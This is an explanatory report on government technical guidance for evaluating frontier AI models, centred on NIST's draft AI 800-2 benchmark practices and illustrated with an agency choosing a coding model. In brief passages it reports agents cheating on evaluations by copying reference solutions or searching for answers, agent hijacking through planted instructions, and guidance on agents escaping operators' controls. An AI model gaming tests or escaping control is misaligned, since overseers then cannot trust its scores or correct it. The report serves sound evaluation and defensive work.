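# Government technical guidance for tracking and evaluating frontier AI capabilities

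## Who publishes evaluation guidance and what it covers

Government standards agencies, AI institutes and regulators publish technical guidance on how to measure what an AI system can do, document what the system is, and monitor it once people use it. Many of these documents concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and many appeared in 2026 as drafts open to comment.

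Suppose a public agency wants a model to help its staff repair software, and two developers report scores of 72% and 64% on the same 500 programming problems. The small print shows that the first developer counted a problem as solved if any of five tries worked, while the second allowed only one try.

The first model solved 72% of the problems at least once in five tries, so its one-try score could be anywhere from about 22% to 72%. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it solves the problem at least once in five tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. Setting this equal to 0.72 gives p of about 0.22, which would be the first model's one-try score if it found every problem equally hard. If it instead solves 72% of the problems every time and the rest never, its one-try score is 72%. The second model's 64% falls inside this range, so the agency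 cannot tell which model is better at a single try.

Guidance exists largely to prevent this. If both developers had followed a common document on how many tries to allow and what to disclose, the agency could have compared their results directly, or at least seen that they were not comparable. The draft NIST AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides guidelines intended to support the validity, transparency and reproducibility of evaluations (NIST, 2026). The example of a buying agency is realistic. According to NIST, its AI centre, CAISI, has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support evaluation at the procurement stage.

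Guidance is not binding on its own. In October 2026, CAISI and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or evaluation, as ExecutiveGov reported. Guidance becomes binding when a law, contract or agreement refers to it. For example, the agency above could require bidders in its tender to report scores as NIST AI 800-2 recommends, and the winner would then have to do so.

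A standard, in the strict sense, is a specification agreed in a formal standards body, such as ISO/IEC internationally or CEN-CENELEC in Europe, though people often use the word for government guidance too. NIST gives these bodies early texts to work from, called "zero drafts". A law imposes duties whether or not anyone agrees with the method. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them.

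NIST also runs tests. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a service that grades models on data unavailable elsewhere (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first areas are quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). A published test result describes one model at one time, such as CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. If a developer advertises that it follows NIST guidance, that does not mean NIST has tested its model. Even a model that CAISI has tested does not necessarily meet a standard.

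### Terms for reading a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The agency's 500 problems are one example, and DualChem is another. The company Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISI to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

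The construct is the capability that evaluators want to measure, here skill at repairing software. A benchmark tests only a sample of that capability, and construct validity is how well the test measures the construct it claims to measure. An agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps) might find the reference solution in a file left on the test machine and copy it. Its score would rise, but the agency would learn nothing about its skill at repair. CAISI has published research on agents that cheat on standard evaluations. Scoring rules can also weaken construct validity. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story that appeared in La Nación, evaluation researcher Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight, where checking only the final booking would miss a huge mistake along the way.

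External validity is how well a result carries over to conditions outside the test. A model may repair small public software projects well but fail on an agency's thirty-year-old payroll code. Evaluators can improve external validity by making the test resemble the setting where the model will be used. CAISI, for example, built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files to study agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read.

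Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. If the 500 problems and their solutions were on a public website when a developer collected its data, the model may be recalling answers. Keeping test data private, as NIST does in its new testing service, helps prevent contamination, but outsiders then cannot check the items for errors.

Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. For example, a model that can run its code and read the error messages may solve problems that it failed without that feedback. NIST AI 800-2 calls this performance optimisation. Poor elicitation makes a score too low and contamination makes it too high, so the scores from two flawed tests of one model can differ in either direction. In security testing, elicitation applies to the attacks on the model. NIST warns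 that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt, and CAISI has built a system that uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for stronger attacks and measures how much effort it takes to break each model.

### The publishing bodies

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, has evaluated AI since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* reports that it has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. It also develops measurement methods, writes guidelines and contributes to voluntary standards. Its two most relevant units here are the Information Technology Laboratory and CAISI. The Laboratory works on technical standards and on measuring the trustworthiness of AI systems. CAISI evaluates frontier models from the United States and abroad and deals with their developers,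 some of whom have signed testing agreements with it.

CAISI has had three names in three years:

- **November 2023:** the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Its task was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium on responsible development.
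- **3 June 2025:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the source of the abbreviation CAISI, in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).
- **By 12 October 2026:** it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

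The centre's mission changed along with its name in 2025. Lutnick said innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", referring to what he called censorship and regulation in the guise of national security. The Department of Commerce directed the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told the centre to assess adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The centre remained responsible for guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers.

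The 2026 renaming seems to have changed much less. The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of the Information Technology Laboratory. The centre's consortium of outside organisations, originally the AI Safety Institute Consortium, became the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). By October, ExecutiveGov was calling it the NIST SI Consortium.

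The new wording comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same scope as the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human ability, but the term does not necessarily have that meaning in US government documents after September 2026. For example, NIST now describes its fingerprint tests of the 1960s as SI evaluation.

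Agencies do not have to change regulations, contracts or historical documents issued before the order, so both sets of terms will appear in government documents for years, and it helps to search for US guidance using both. The definition may also change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new statutory one.

CAISI's independence is in some doubt. In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that a White House office had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. The AP also reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent leader and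 had stopped publishing its research. The last claim needs qualifying, because the incident practices came out in October. Congress's questions, which began in August, were about the centre's reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. This evidence suggests that the centre stopped publishing test results but continued to publish guidance.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, part of the UK's science and technology ministry. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It tests frontier models, sometimes jointly with CAISI, as it did when evaluating the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It also maintains Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations.

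The European AI Office is part of the European Commission. Unlike the other bodies, it oversees legal requirements, namely the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A developer that departs from NIST's advice need only consider its reputation and its contracts, but one that departs from the Commission's advice may have to show the AI Office that it meets its legal duties in some other way.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital industries, publishes testing guidance for companies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, does research on evaluation. Japan's AI Safety Institute, established in February 2024 and housed in a government agency for information technology, has published a guide to evaluating AI safety.

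These governments meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States announced the plan for the network in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, as the Seoul AI summit opened in May 2024. The members first convened that November in San Francisco, when the network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

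NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluation, which the Network published on 13 February 2026. The list followed a December 2025 meeting in San Diego that CAISI hosted. NIST says the consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work, including the draft of NIST AI 800-2. Agreement between the list and the draft is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the ten governments had arrived at the same practices separately.

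### NIST's numbering and the eight cases

NIST's work on AI "test, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV) goes back to the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and testing falls mainly under "measure". The framework recommends testing and lists qualities to test for, such as reliability and security, but gives little detail on how to run a particular test. Later documents provide that detail. The framework is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and in March 2026 NIST listed a revised version among its upcoming work.

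The framework is NIST AI 100-1. The AI 100 series also includes other foundational documents, such as a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Readers will see the AI 200 series less often; AI 200-1 classifies how people use AI. AI 600-1 applies the framework to generative AI. The AI 800 series comes from CAISI and contains most of the advice on evaluating frontier models, beginning with AI 800-1 on the risk of misuse.

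NIST AI 800-2 is easily confused with NIST's SP (Special Publication) 800 series, which covers cybersecurity and includes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, and SP 800-61, on incident response. Documents with numbers beginning SP 2400 are also Special Publications and not part of the AI series. The title page shows whether a document is a draft, since the number does not. For a draft, it is worth checking whether a later version has replaced it.

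The table lists the eight cases. "Uplift" in the fourth row is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. "Training compute" in the sixth row is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Case | Publisher | Date | Status | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practices for benchmark evaluations (NIST AI 800-2) | NIST, through CAISI | Early 2026 | Draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 | Evaluators who run automated tests |
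| Statistical methods for benchmark scores (NIST AI 800-3) | NIST, through CAISI | Early 2026 | Published report | Evaluators who analyse and report scores |
| Guide for third-party evaluators | International Network | 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Organisations that test models they neither developed nor deploy |
| Measuring uplift | NIST | 2026 | Draft | Researchers who run studies with human participants |
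| Testing AI applications | NIST; Singapore's IMDA | NIST outline public by March 2026; first Singapore draft May 2025 | NIST: zero draft for standards bodies; Singapore: voluntary guidance | Organisations that build or deploy applications |
| Training compute and model architecture | European Commission | From July 2025 | Guidance on duties under the AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models |
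| Model evaluation under the Code of Practice | European Commission, from a text by independent experts | July 2025 | Final; voluntary to sign, linked to the AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Monitoring after deployment (NIST AI 800-4) | NIST, through CAISI | Early 2026 | Published report on practices and challenges | Organisations that run or study AI systems in use |

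## NIST's draft practices for benchmark evaluations

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers benchmarks that a program grades, like the one behind the 72% and 64% scores. CAISI released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No later version seems to have appeared by late November. NIST may renumber the document, so it is worth searching for a later version by title as well as by number. CAISI's 24 November draft on uplift has the number SP 2400-801, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

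The draft contains nine practices and a glossary. Practices 1.1 and 1.2 cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, Practices 2.1 to 2.4 cover running the test, and Practices 3.1 to 3.3 cover analysis and reporting. CAISI wrote them mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. It calls the practices preliminary and asked commenters which ones evaluators already follow and which are only emerging. A contract that requires bidders to follow NIST AI 800-2 should therefore name the January draft, because otherwise a later version may change what the bidders have agreed to.

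Suppose the agency stops relying on the developers' scores and tests both models itself. Model A is the one advertised at 72%, and model B is the one advertised at 64%. The test results below are invented to show how the practices fit together.

### Writing the objective and choosing benchmarks

Practice 1.1 asks evaluators to define their objectives. An objective should state both the construct and how the evaluator will use the measurements, as Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports. "Find out which model is better at coding" does neither. The agency could write:

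> Estimate how often each model repairs a defect in our payroll system in one try, without human help, so that the procurement board can choose one of the two for a one-year licence.

The intended use affects what the test has to measure. This board only has to know which model repairs more defects. If the agency planned to let a model change the payroll code unattended, it would also have to know how much damage the model's worst repairs do. Practice 1.1 allows for this by treating the measurement of worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

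The next decision is whether an automated benchmark suits the objective. According to Smith, such benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when the question is subjective, conditions keep changing, or people work alongside the model. Repairing a known software defect fits well because the defect report sets the task, a program can check whether the software now behaves correctly, and the defect does not change from year to year.

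The board may have other questions that benchmarks are poorly suited to answer. Programmers would have to review the repairs to judge whether they are easy to read. The agency would need an experiment with people to find out whether staff work faster with the model, because that depends on the staff.

NIST suggests that benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. This is reasonable, but limited resources do not make a benchmark any better at measuring whether staff work faster. CAISI mostly uses automated evaluations in areas where a program can check the answer. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics as such areas.

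Under Practice 1.2, evaluators select benchmarks and document what each one measures and whether it measures the objective directly or only as a proxy. The 500 public problems are a proxy because they come from small public projects, whereas the payroll code is thirty years old. For a more direct measure, the agency collects 208 payroll defects that its programmers have already fixed, each with the regression test they wrote at the time (a short program that fails if the defect is present and passes otherwise). The public problems are still useful for checking the agency's set-up. If the agency runs model B on them under the developer's published settings and gets 40% instead of 64%, its set-up is probably faulty.

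CAISI is to help the General Services Administration select and interpret benchmarks, and the two plan to write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

### Fixing the protocol

A test protocol is the set of operating rules for a test, such as the prompt, the tools, the number of tries and the point at which the evaluator stops the model. Practice 2.1 concerns its design. Smith's summary gives three principles for it:

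- comparability, so that differences in score reflect differences between models;
- external validity, so that the test resembles real use;
- cost control, since a model that spends more effort on reasoning can score higher.

Princeton University lists a fourth, performance optimisation (capability elicitation).

Evaluators will often have to trade one principle against another. Suppose model A's developer trained it to edit files with a special tool. Giving both models the same plain command line would serve comparability, but giving model A its tool would serve performance optimisation, and also external validity if the tool comes with the licence. The agency could reasonably choose either setup, provided it records its choice. With only about 200 defects, it can also run model A both ways and report both scores.

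The settings to record include the number of tries per item, which Princeton's researchers find in the draft's list of scoring settings. A blog post, DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), adds reasoning effort and temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word. The agency's protocol might look like this:

| Setting | The agency's choice | Reason |
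|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated version of each model | A developer can change a model and keep its name |
| Tries per defect | One | The objective is about a single try |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | Each developer's default, written down | More reasoning can raise both score and cost |
| Prompt | One wording for all defects; two more wordings on a sample of 50 | The sample shows how far the score depends on phrasing |
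| Internet access | None, but an offline copy of the programming manuals | The model cannot look up a published fix |
| Budget | A fixed number of tokens per defect | Neither model can win by spending more |
| Scoring | Regression tests that the model can neither read nor edit | The model cannot write code to fit the test |

Smith reports that CAISI considers internet access a particularly important choice because a model that can search the web may find the answers. This is a serious risk for the public problems, since the original fixes are probably online. But cutting off the internet makes the test less realistic, because the agency's programmers often look things up, and the model will too once they start using it. The offline manuals restore some of that realism without exposing the fixes.

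Searching for answers is one form of evaluation cheating. After finding cases in its own agent evaluations, NIST suggested that evaluators close loopholes in task design, put clear rules in the prompt and review transcripts for cheating. It also suggested that each benchmark come with standard expectations about what an agent may do. Without them, one evaluator may count a web search as cheating while another counts it as good research, and their scores would not be comparable.

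### Token budgets for agents

An agent can work on a defect for hours, so the evaluator has to set a limit. DCOD reports a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output, where tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. The limit is meant to stop one system from beating another by using unlimited computing power.

The 500,000 figure is best read as an illustration, because DCOD introduces it as an example and neither Smith's summary nor the Princeton comment mentions it. DCOD is also imprecise about the draft's status, since its headline says NIST is "imposing" standards that are voluntary. Evaluators should find the figure in the draft before citing it as a NIST limit.

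DCOD does not give the weights, and they matter a great deal. An agent typically rereads the whole record so far at each step, so its input grows much faster than its output. Suppose the record starts as a defect report of 2,000 tokens and each step adds another 2,000, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. After n steps the model has read 1,000 × n(n + 1) tokens in total and written 1,000 × n.

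If input and output tokens count equally, a budget of 500,000 tokens allows 21 steps. If an input token counts for a tenth of an output token, roughly reflecting the lower price developers tend to charge for input, the same budget allows 65 steps. A model that needs 40 steps to repair a typical payroll defect would fail to repair most defects under the first rule but have tokens left over under the second. The agency should therefore publish the weights along with the total budget.

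The agency should also count how many attempts ended because the budget ran out. If model A hit the limit on 60 defects and model B on 5, the budget may determine which model ranks higher. The agency could then rerun those 65 attempts with twice the budget and see whether the ranking changes.

### Checking that the test works

Practice 2.3 covers tracking results over time, and Practice 2.4 covers debugging the evaluation. The agency can catch many errors with two simple checks. It can submit each defect's historical fix, which should pass, and the unchanged code, which should fail. In the example, 8 of the 208 regression tests pass on the unchanged code, perhaps because a later update removed the defect. An agent that did nothing would have gained almost four percentage points from those 8 tests, so the agency drops them, which leaves 200.

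The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, tried out NIST's draft practices by testing whether several language models steered homebuyers by race when recommending houses. People who read the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed, according to NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The NFHA also had trouble with its judge model, the language model that marked the answers. If the provider withdraws such a model, which it can do at any time, the evaluator cannot repeat the test. The agency avoids this by scoring with regression tests, which it owns.

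### Reporting no more than the test measured

Model B repairs 104 of the 200 defects (52%) and model A repairs 76 (38%). In Practice 3.1, on statistical analysis, CAISI recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors. A simple calculation gives a difference of 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 24. This is enough for the board's purpose, although the true gap could be small. NIST AI 800-3, announced in NIST's *New Report*, covers better methods.

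In Practice 3.2, on sharing details and data, the draft recommends that evaluators consider reporting results item by item as well as in total, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Besides raising confidentiality concerns, releasing transcripts could spoil the agency's test for next year, because they would contain the defects and some correct repairs, which a developer could collect as training data. The agency could publish its protocol and a list of the types of defects each model repaired, and let an outside evaluator read the transcripts in private.

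Practice 3.3 asks for qualified claims. The agency's report may contain a sentence like this:

> Model B repaired 52% of 200 past defects from our payroll system and model A repaired 38%, a difference of 14 points (95% interval 4 to 24). Each model had one try per defect, no internet access and a fixed token budget. We judged the repairs with our regression tests.

The result does not justify claiming that model B is the better programmer, because the test covered one old system and one kind of task. It also does not justify predicting that model B will repair half of the agency's future payroll defects. The test set contains only defects that the agency's programmers managed to fix, so model B will probably do worse on the full queue, which includes those they could not fix. The qualifier "as judged by our regression tests" is also necessary, because a repair can pass its test and break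 something else.

Such qualifications tend to get lost as evaluation results pass from reader to reader. The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, argued in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that these results increasingly inform insurance, credentialing and regulatory compliance, and that the draft should acknowledge readers who are not technical. An insurer who sees only "52%" might well take it as the chance that a repair is safe. The request seems reasonable and is close to what CAISI already intends, since CAISI invited comments from business decision-makers and procurement specialists who use evaluation reports.

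### The limits of public benchmarks

The agency collected its own set of defects partly because the public problems may be contaminated, a risk that Practice 1.2 covers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fraction c of the items and solves the others at a rate p. Its score is s = c + (1 − c)p, which rearranges to p = (s − c)/(1 − c). If model B scored 64% on the 500 public problems and had memorised the answers to 100 of them, its rate on the rest would be (0.64 − 0.20)/0.80, or 55%. This correction is difficult to apply because evaluators rarely know c.

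A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a benchmark place in its files. According to DCOD's account of the draft, experts recommend canary strings for checking whether a model's training data included the test questions. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. An evaluator can also give a model the first part of the string and ask for the rest. If the missing part has eight characters, each one of sixteen possible symbols, a model that was not trained on the string would guess it correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

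A correct completion is therefore strong evidence that the model was trained on text containing the string, though that text might have been an article about the benchmark that didn't include the questions. A failed completion is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on the questions, because someone may have copied them to another website without the string, or the model may have learned the answers without memorising the string. The agency should still put a canary string in its payroll set before it sends anything to a developer's servers. It should also have both developers agree in writing not to train on the material, because running the test exposes the questions to them.

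Saturation is a separate problem that also affects clean benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Two models that score 97% and 98% on 500 problems differ by only five problems. If ten of the problems have faulty answer keys, the difference may reflect only which model happened to match the faulty answers. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model falls below the frontier, but it is almost no help to an agency choosing between two of the best.

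Governments have started to keep test data private in response. Scale AI withheld the data for its DualChem chemistry benchmark, and its policy head told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale has a commercial interest in saying so, but the arithmetic above suggests the concern is sound. DualChem is still some way from saturation, since the best of the roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered about 67% of its 600 questions correctly.

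### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme applies the same idea on a larger scale. The road map of 24 July 2026 sets out two ways to take part (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it, and they learn how leading models do on that task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and plans to publish a leaderboard with scores and measures of uncertainty.

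The programme launched with three tests and results from one model. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that it began with vision language models, which process images as well as text. Its public safety tasks use video, and NIST plans to add natural language processing later, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. NIST hopes to run hundreds of tests eventually. The road map divides this growth into four phases but gives no dates, because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part.

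So the programme cannot yet help the agency choose between models A and B, because none of its tests involves repairing software. The agency could in principle become a data provider and offer its 200 defects, and it would then get results from a neutral tester for other models as well. But NIST will accept only a very limited number of new tests in the first phase. Payroll code may well also include controlled government information, and NIST lists secure handling of such information only as an aim for the finished programme.

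Some problems will remain even at the programme's full size. Withholding test data deals with contamination, but a secret test can still measure the wrong construct. Developers also volunteer their models, so a model may be missing from the leaderboard because its developer expected a poor result. If developers may submit many versions of a model and keep the best result, scores will rise partly through luck. The size of this effect will depend on how often NIST allows resubmission.

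### The case for measuring reliability

The Princeton researchers approve of the draft's three-part structure. They object that benchmark evaluations measure almost nothing except accuracy, and that accuracy leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know about an agent. They propose measuring four other properties as well.

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The researchers look at the outcome, the steps taken and the resources used.
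- Robustness is how well performance holds up when a tool fails, when data arrive in a different format or when someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks explicit rules, and how much harm results.

Model B's 52% score shows why consistency matters. The model might always repair the same 104 defects and never the other 96, or it might have a 52% chance of repairing each defect on every try. A single run cannot distinguish these cases, but five tries per defect could. The first kind of model would succeed on all five tries for 52% of the defects, and the second for about 4% (0.52⁵).

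Princeton's researchers prefer the first kind of model, because the agency can find out which defects it cannot handle and send those to a programmer. This seems right when nobody can easily check the model's work. But if the agency has a reliable test for each new defect, it can let the model try again until the test passes. The second kind would then repair about 97% of the defects within five tries, while the first would stay at 52%. New defects seldom come with a test, so the researchers' preference probably holds for most of the agency's work.

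Predictability has two easily confused parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence on the tasks it completes than on those it fails. If model B succeeded on 52% of defects and gave 52% confidence for every one, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the agency decide which repairs to check.

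The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Agents often coped well with real faults, such as a service that timed out, but could fail when someone phrased the same request differently. Most agents could not tell which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

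On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, the researchers used a language model to check the transcripts against a list of rules. The most common violation was making an incorrect charge or refund. They also found that errors in the answer key distorted the predictability measures, because an agent that confidently gave a right answer looked overconfident when the key marked it wrong. When they removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

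The researchers call these findings preliminary and acknowledge that they used a limited set of benchmarks. The study also includes none of the frontier models released in 2026, so it cannot show whether reliability has continued to grow slowly. It does show that accuracy and reliability can diverge, which is the more important result for drafting guidance.

Most of what the researchers ask for fits the draft's scope. According to their comment, CAISI states in the introduction that the draft focuses on capabilities but that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. The draft already covers the number of tries per item, sensitivity to prompt wording and the release of transcripts, but measuring an agent's confidence would be new. The researchers mainly want CAISI to expect practices that the draft leaves optional. They want reliability added as a design principle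 and repeated runs made a basic requirement of any protocol.

The disagreement over repeated runs is partly about money. The draft treats the number of tries as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Five tries on 200 defects means 1,000 attempts per model. For about the same price, the agency could try 1,000 different defects once each, if it had them, and estimate accuracy more precisely. The better choice depends on the written objective. Single runs are enough for the board that has to pick one of two models, but an agency about to let a model work unattended needs repeated runs. A fixed requirement would make evaluations like the board's more expensive for little benefit, so CAISI would do better to tie repeated runs to the intended use under Practice 1.1.

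The Princeton work has already reached other official guidance. The International Network's July guide for third-party evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover agent evaluations. For questions about them, including agent reliability, it refers readers to sources including NIST AI 800-2 and work by Stephan Rabanser, the first author of the Princeton study.

### The case for testing discrimination

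The NFHA and 17 other organisations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology, criticised the first part of the draft. After the housing test, the NFHA concluded that the most important decisions come when evaluators define what to measure and why. Evaluators could follow every later practice and still miss racial steering because they had not made it an objective.

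The coalition wants Practice 1.1 to recommend tests for disparate treatment and disparate impact in high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment here means that a model gives different outputs for inputs that differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race. Disparate impact means unequal outcomes for protected groups, which can arise even when a system treats identical cases alike. Under Practice 1.2, evaluators would record whether a benchmark can detect such differences. The coalition also wants the draft to list discriminatory outputs as worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess wherever civil rights law applies.

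Automated benchmarks are well suited to testing for disparate treatment. An evaluator can write a thousand homebuyer profiles, produce two versions of each that differ only in the buyer's stated race, and have a program compare the neighbourhoods the model recommends. The task is structured and verifiable, and discrimination is the kind of behavioural property that the draft's introduction allows for.

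Such a test would also need the repeated runs that Princeton's researchers recommend. Suppose the model recommends a different neighbourhood in 15% of the pairs, but also changes its answer in 12% of cases when it receives the same profile twice. Most of the 15% is then random variation, and the evaluator would have to check whether the changes go in one direction, for example towards poorer neighbourhoods for Black buyers.

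Other requests go beyond the scope of NIST AI 800-2. The coalition asks for human review, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), field testing and monitoring after deployment. These are sensible for a system that recommends houses, but they are not automated benchmarks. NIST states that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and expects to write separate guidelines for other types of evaluation. Advice on what to do when a test reveals harm fits better in the AI Risk Management Framework. The coalition also asks NIST to put resources into public benchmarks for housing and similar fields, which is a decision about NIST's budget. Where the coalition asks NIST to "require" something, the document can only recommend it because it is voluntary.

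The proposals on discrimination may also face a political obstacle. The administration might see a new recommendation to test for disparate impact as a retreat from its instruction to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. Even if the proposals are not adopted, federal buyers may get a way to test for bias. FedScoop reported that the General Services Administration's draft contract clause would give the government rights to evaluate the AI systems it buys, including for bias.

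## NIST's statistical methods for benchmark scores

The draft practices recommend that evaluators report their uncertainty, and NIST AI 800-3 is about how to calculate it. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) wrote the report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which came out in February 2026. It demonstrates statistical methods and does not list practices to follow. It distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate:

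- Benchmark accuracy is how well a model performs on the particular items in the benchmark.
- Generalised accuracy is how well it would perform on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark.

The average score estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, so a developer who advertises "70%" has not said which it means. The two estimates differ in their uncertainty. If a contract requires a model to repair at least 65% of 200 named defects, the agency needs benchmark accuracy. If it wants to know how the model will do on next year's defects, it needs generalised accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks a fixed set of questions is seldom the real target. His exceptions include a driving test whose questions are public and a list of important unsolved problems.

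Many researchers report no uncertainty of either kind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles published between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Calculating the two intervals

Suppose the agency tests a newer model, model C, on its 200 payroll defects. It allows five tries per defect, and the model succeeds on 70% of all tries.

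Let xᵢ be the probability that model C repairs defect i on one try. The between-item variance, σ²_B, is the variance of xᵢ across defects, and it is large when some defects are easy for the model and others are hard. The within-item variance, σ²_W, is the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), and it is large when the model often repairs a defect on one try and fails to repair the same defect on the next. For pass/fail scores, the two add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is mean accuracy. Here the sum is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, which we suppose splits into 0.12 between items and 0.09 within items.

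Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the variance of an average score over n items with K tries each, treating the items as a random draw from a larger population:

Variance for generalised accuracy = σ²_B/n + σ²_W/(nK)

If only the fixed set of items matters, the first term drops out:

Variance for benchmark accuracy = σ²_W/(nK)

For model C, the variance of benchmark accuracy is 0.09/1,000 = 0.00009. The standard error is the square root, 0.0095, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 1.9 percentage points. For generalised accuracy, the variance is 0.12/200 + 0.00009 = 0.00069, which gives a margin of 5.1 points.

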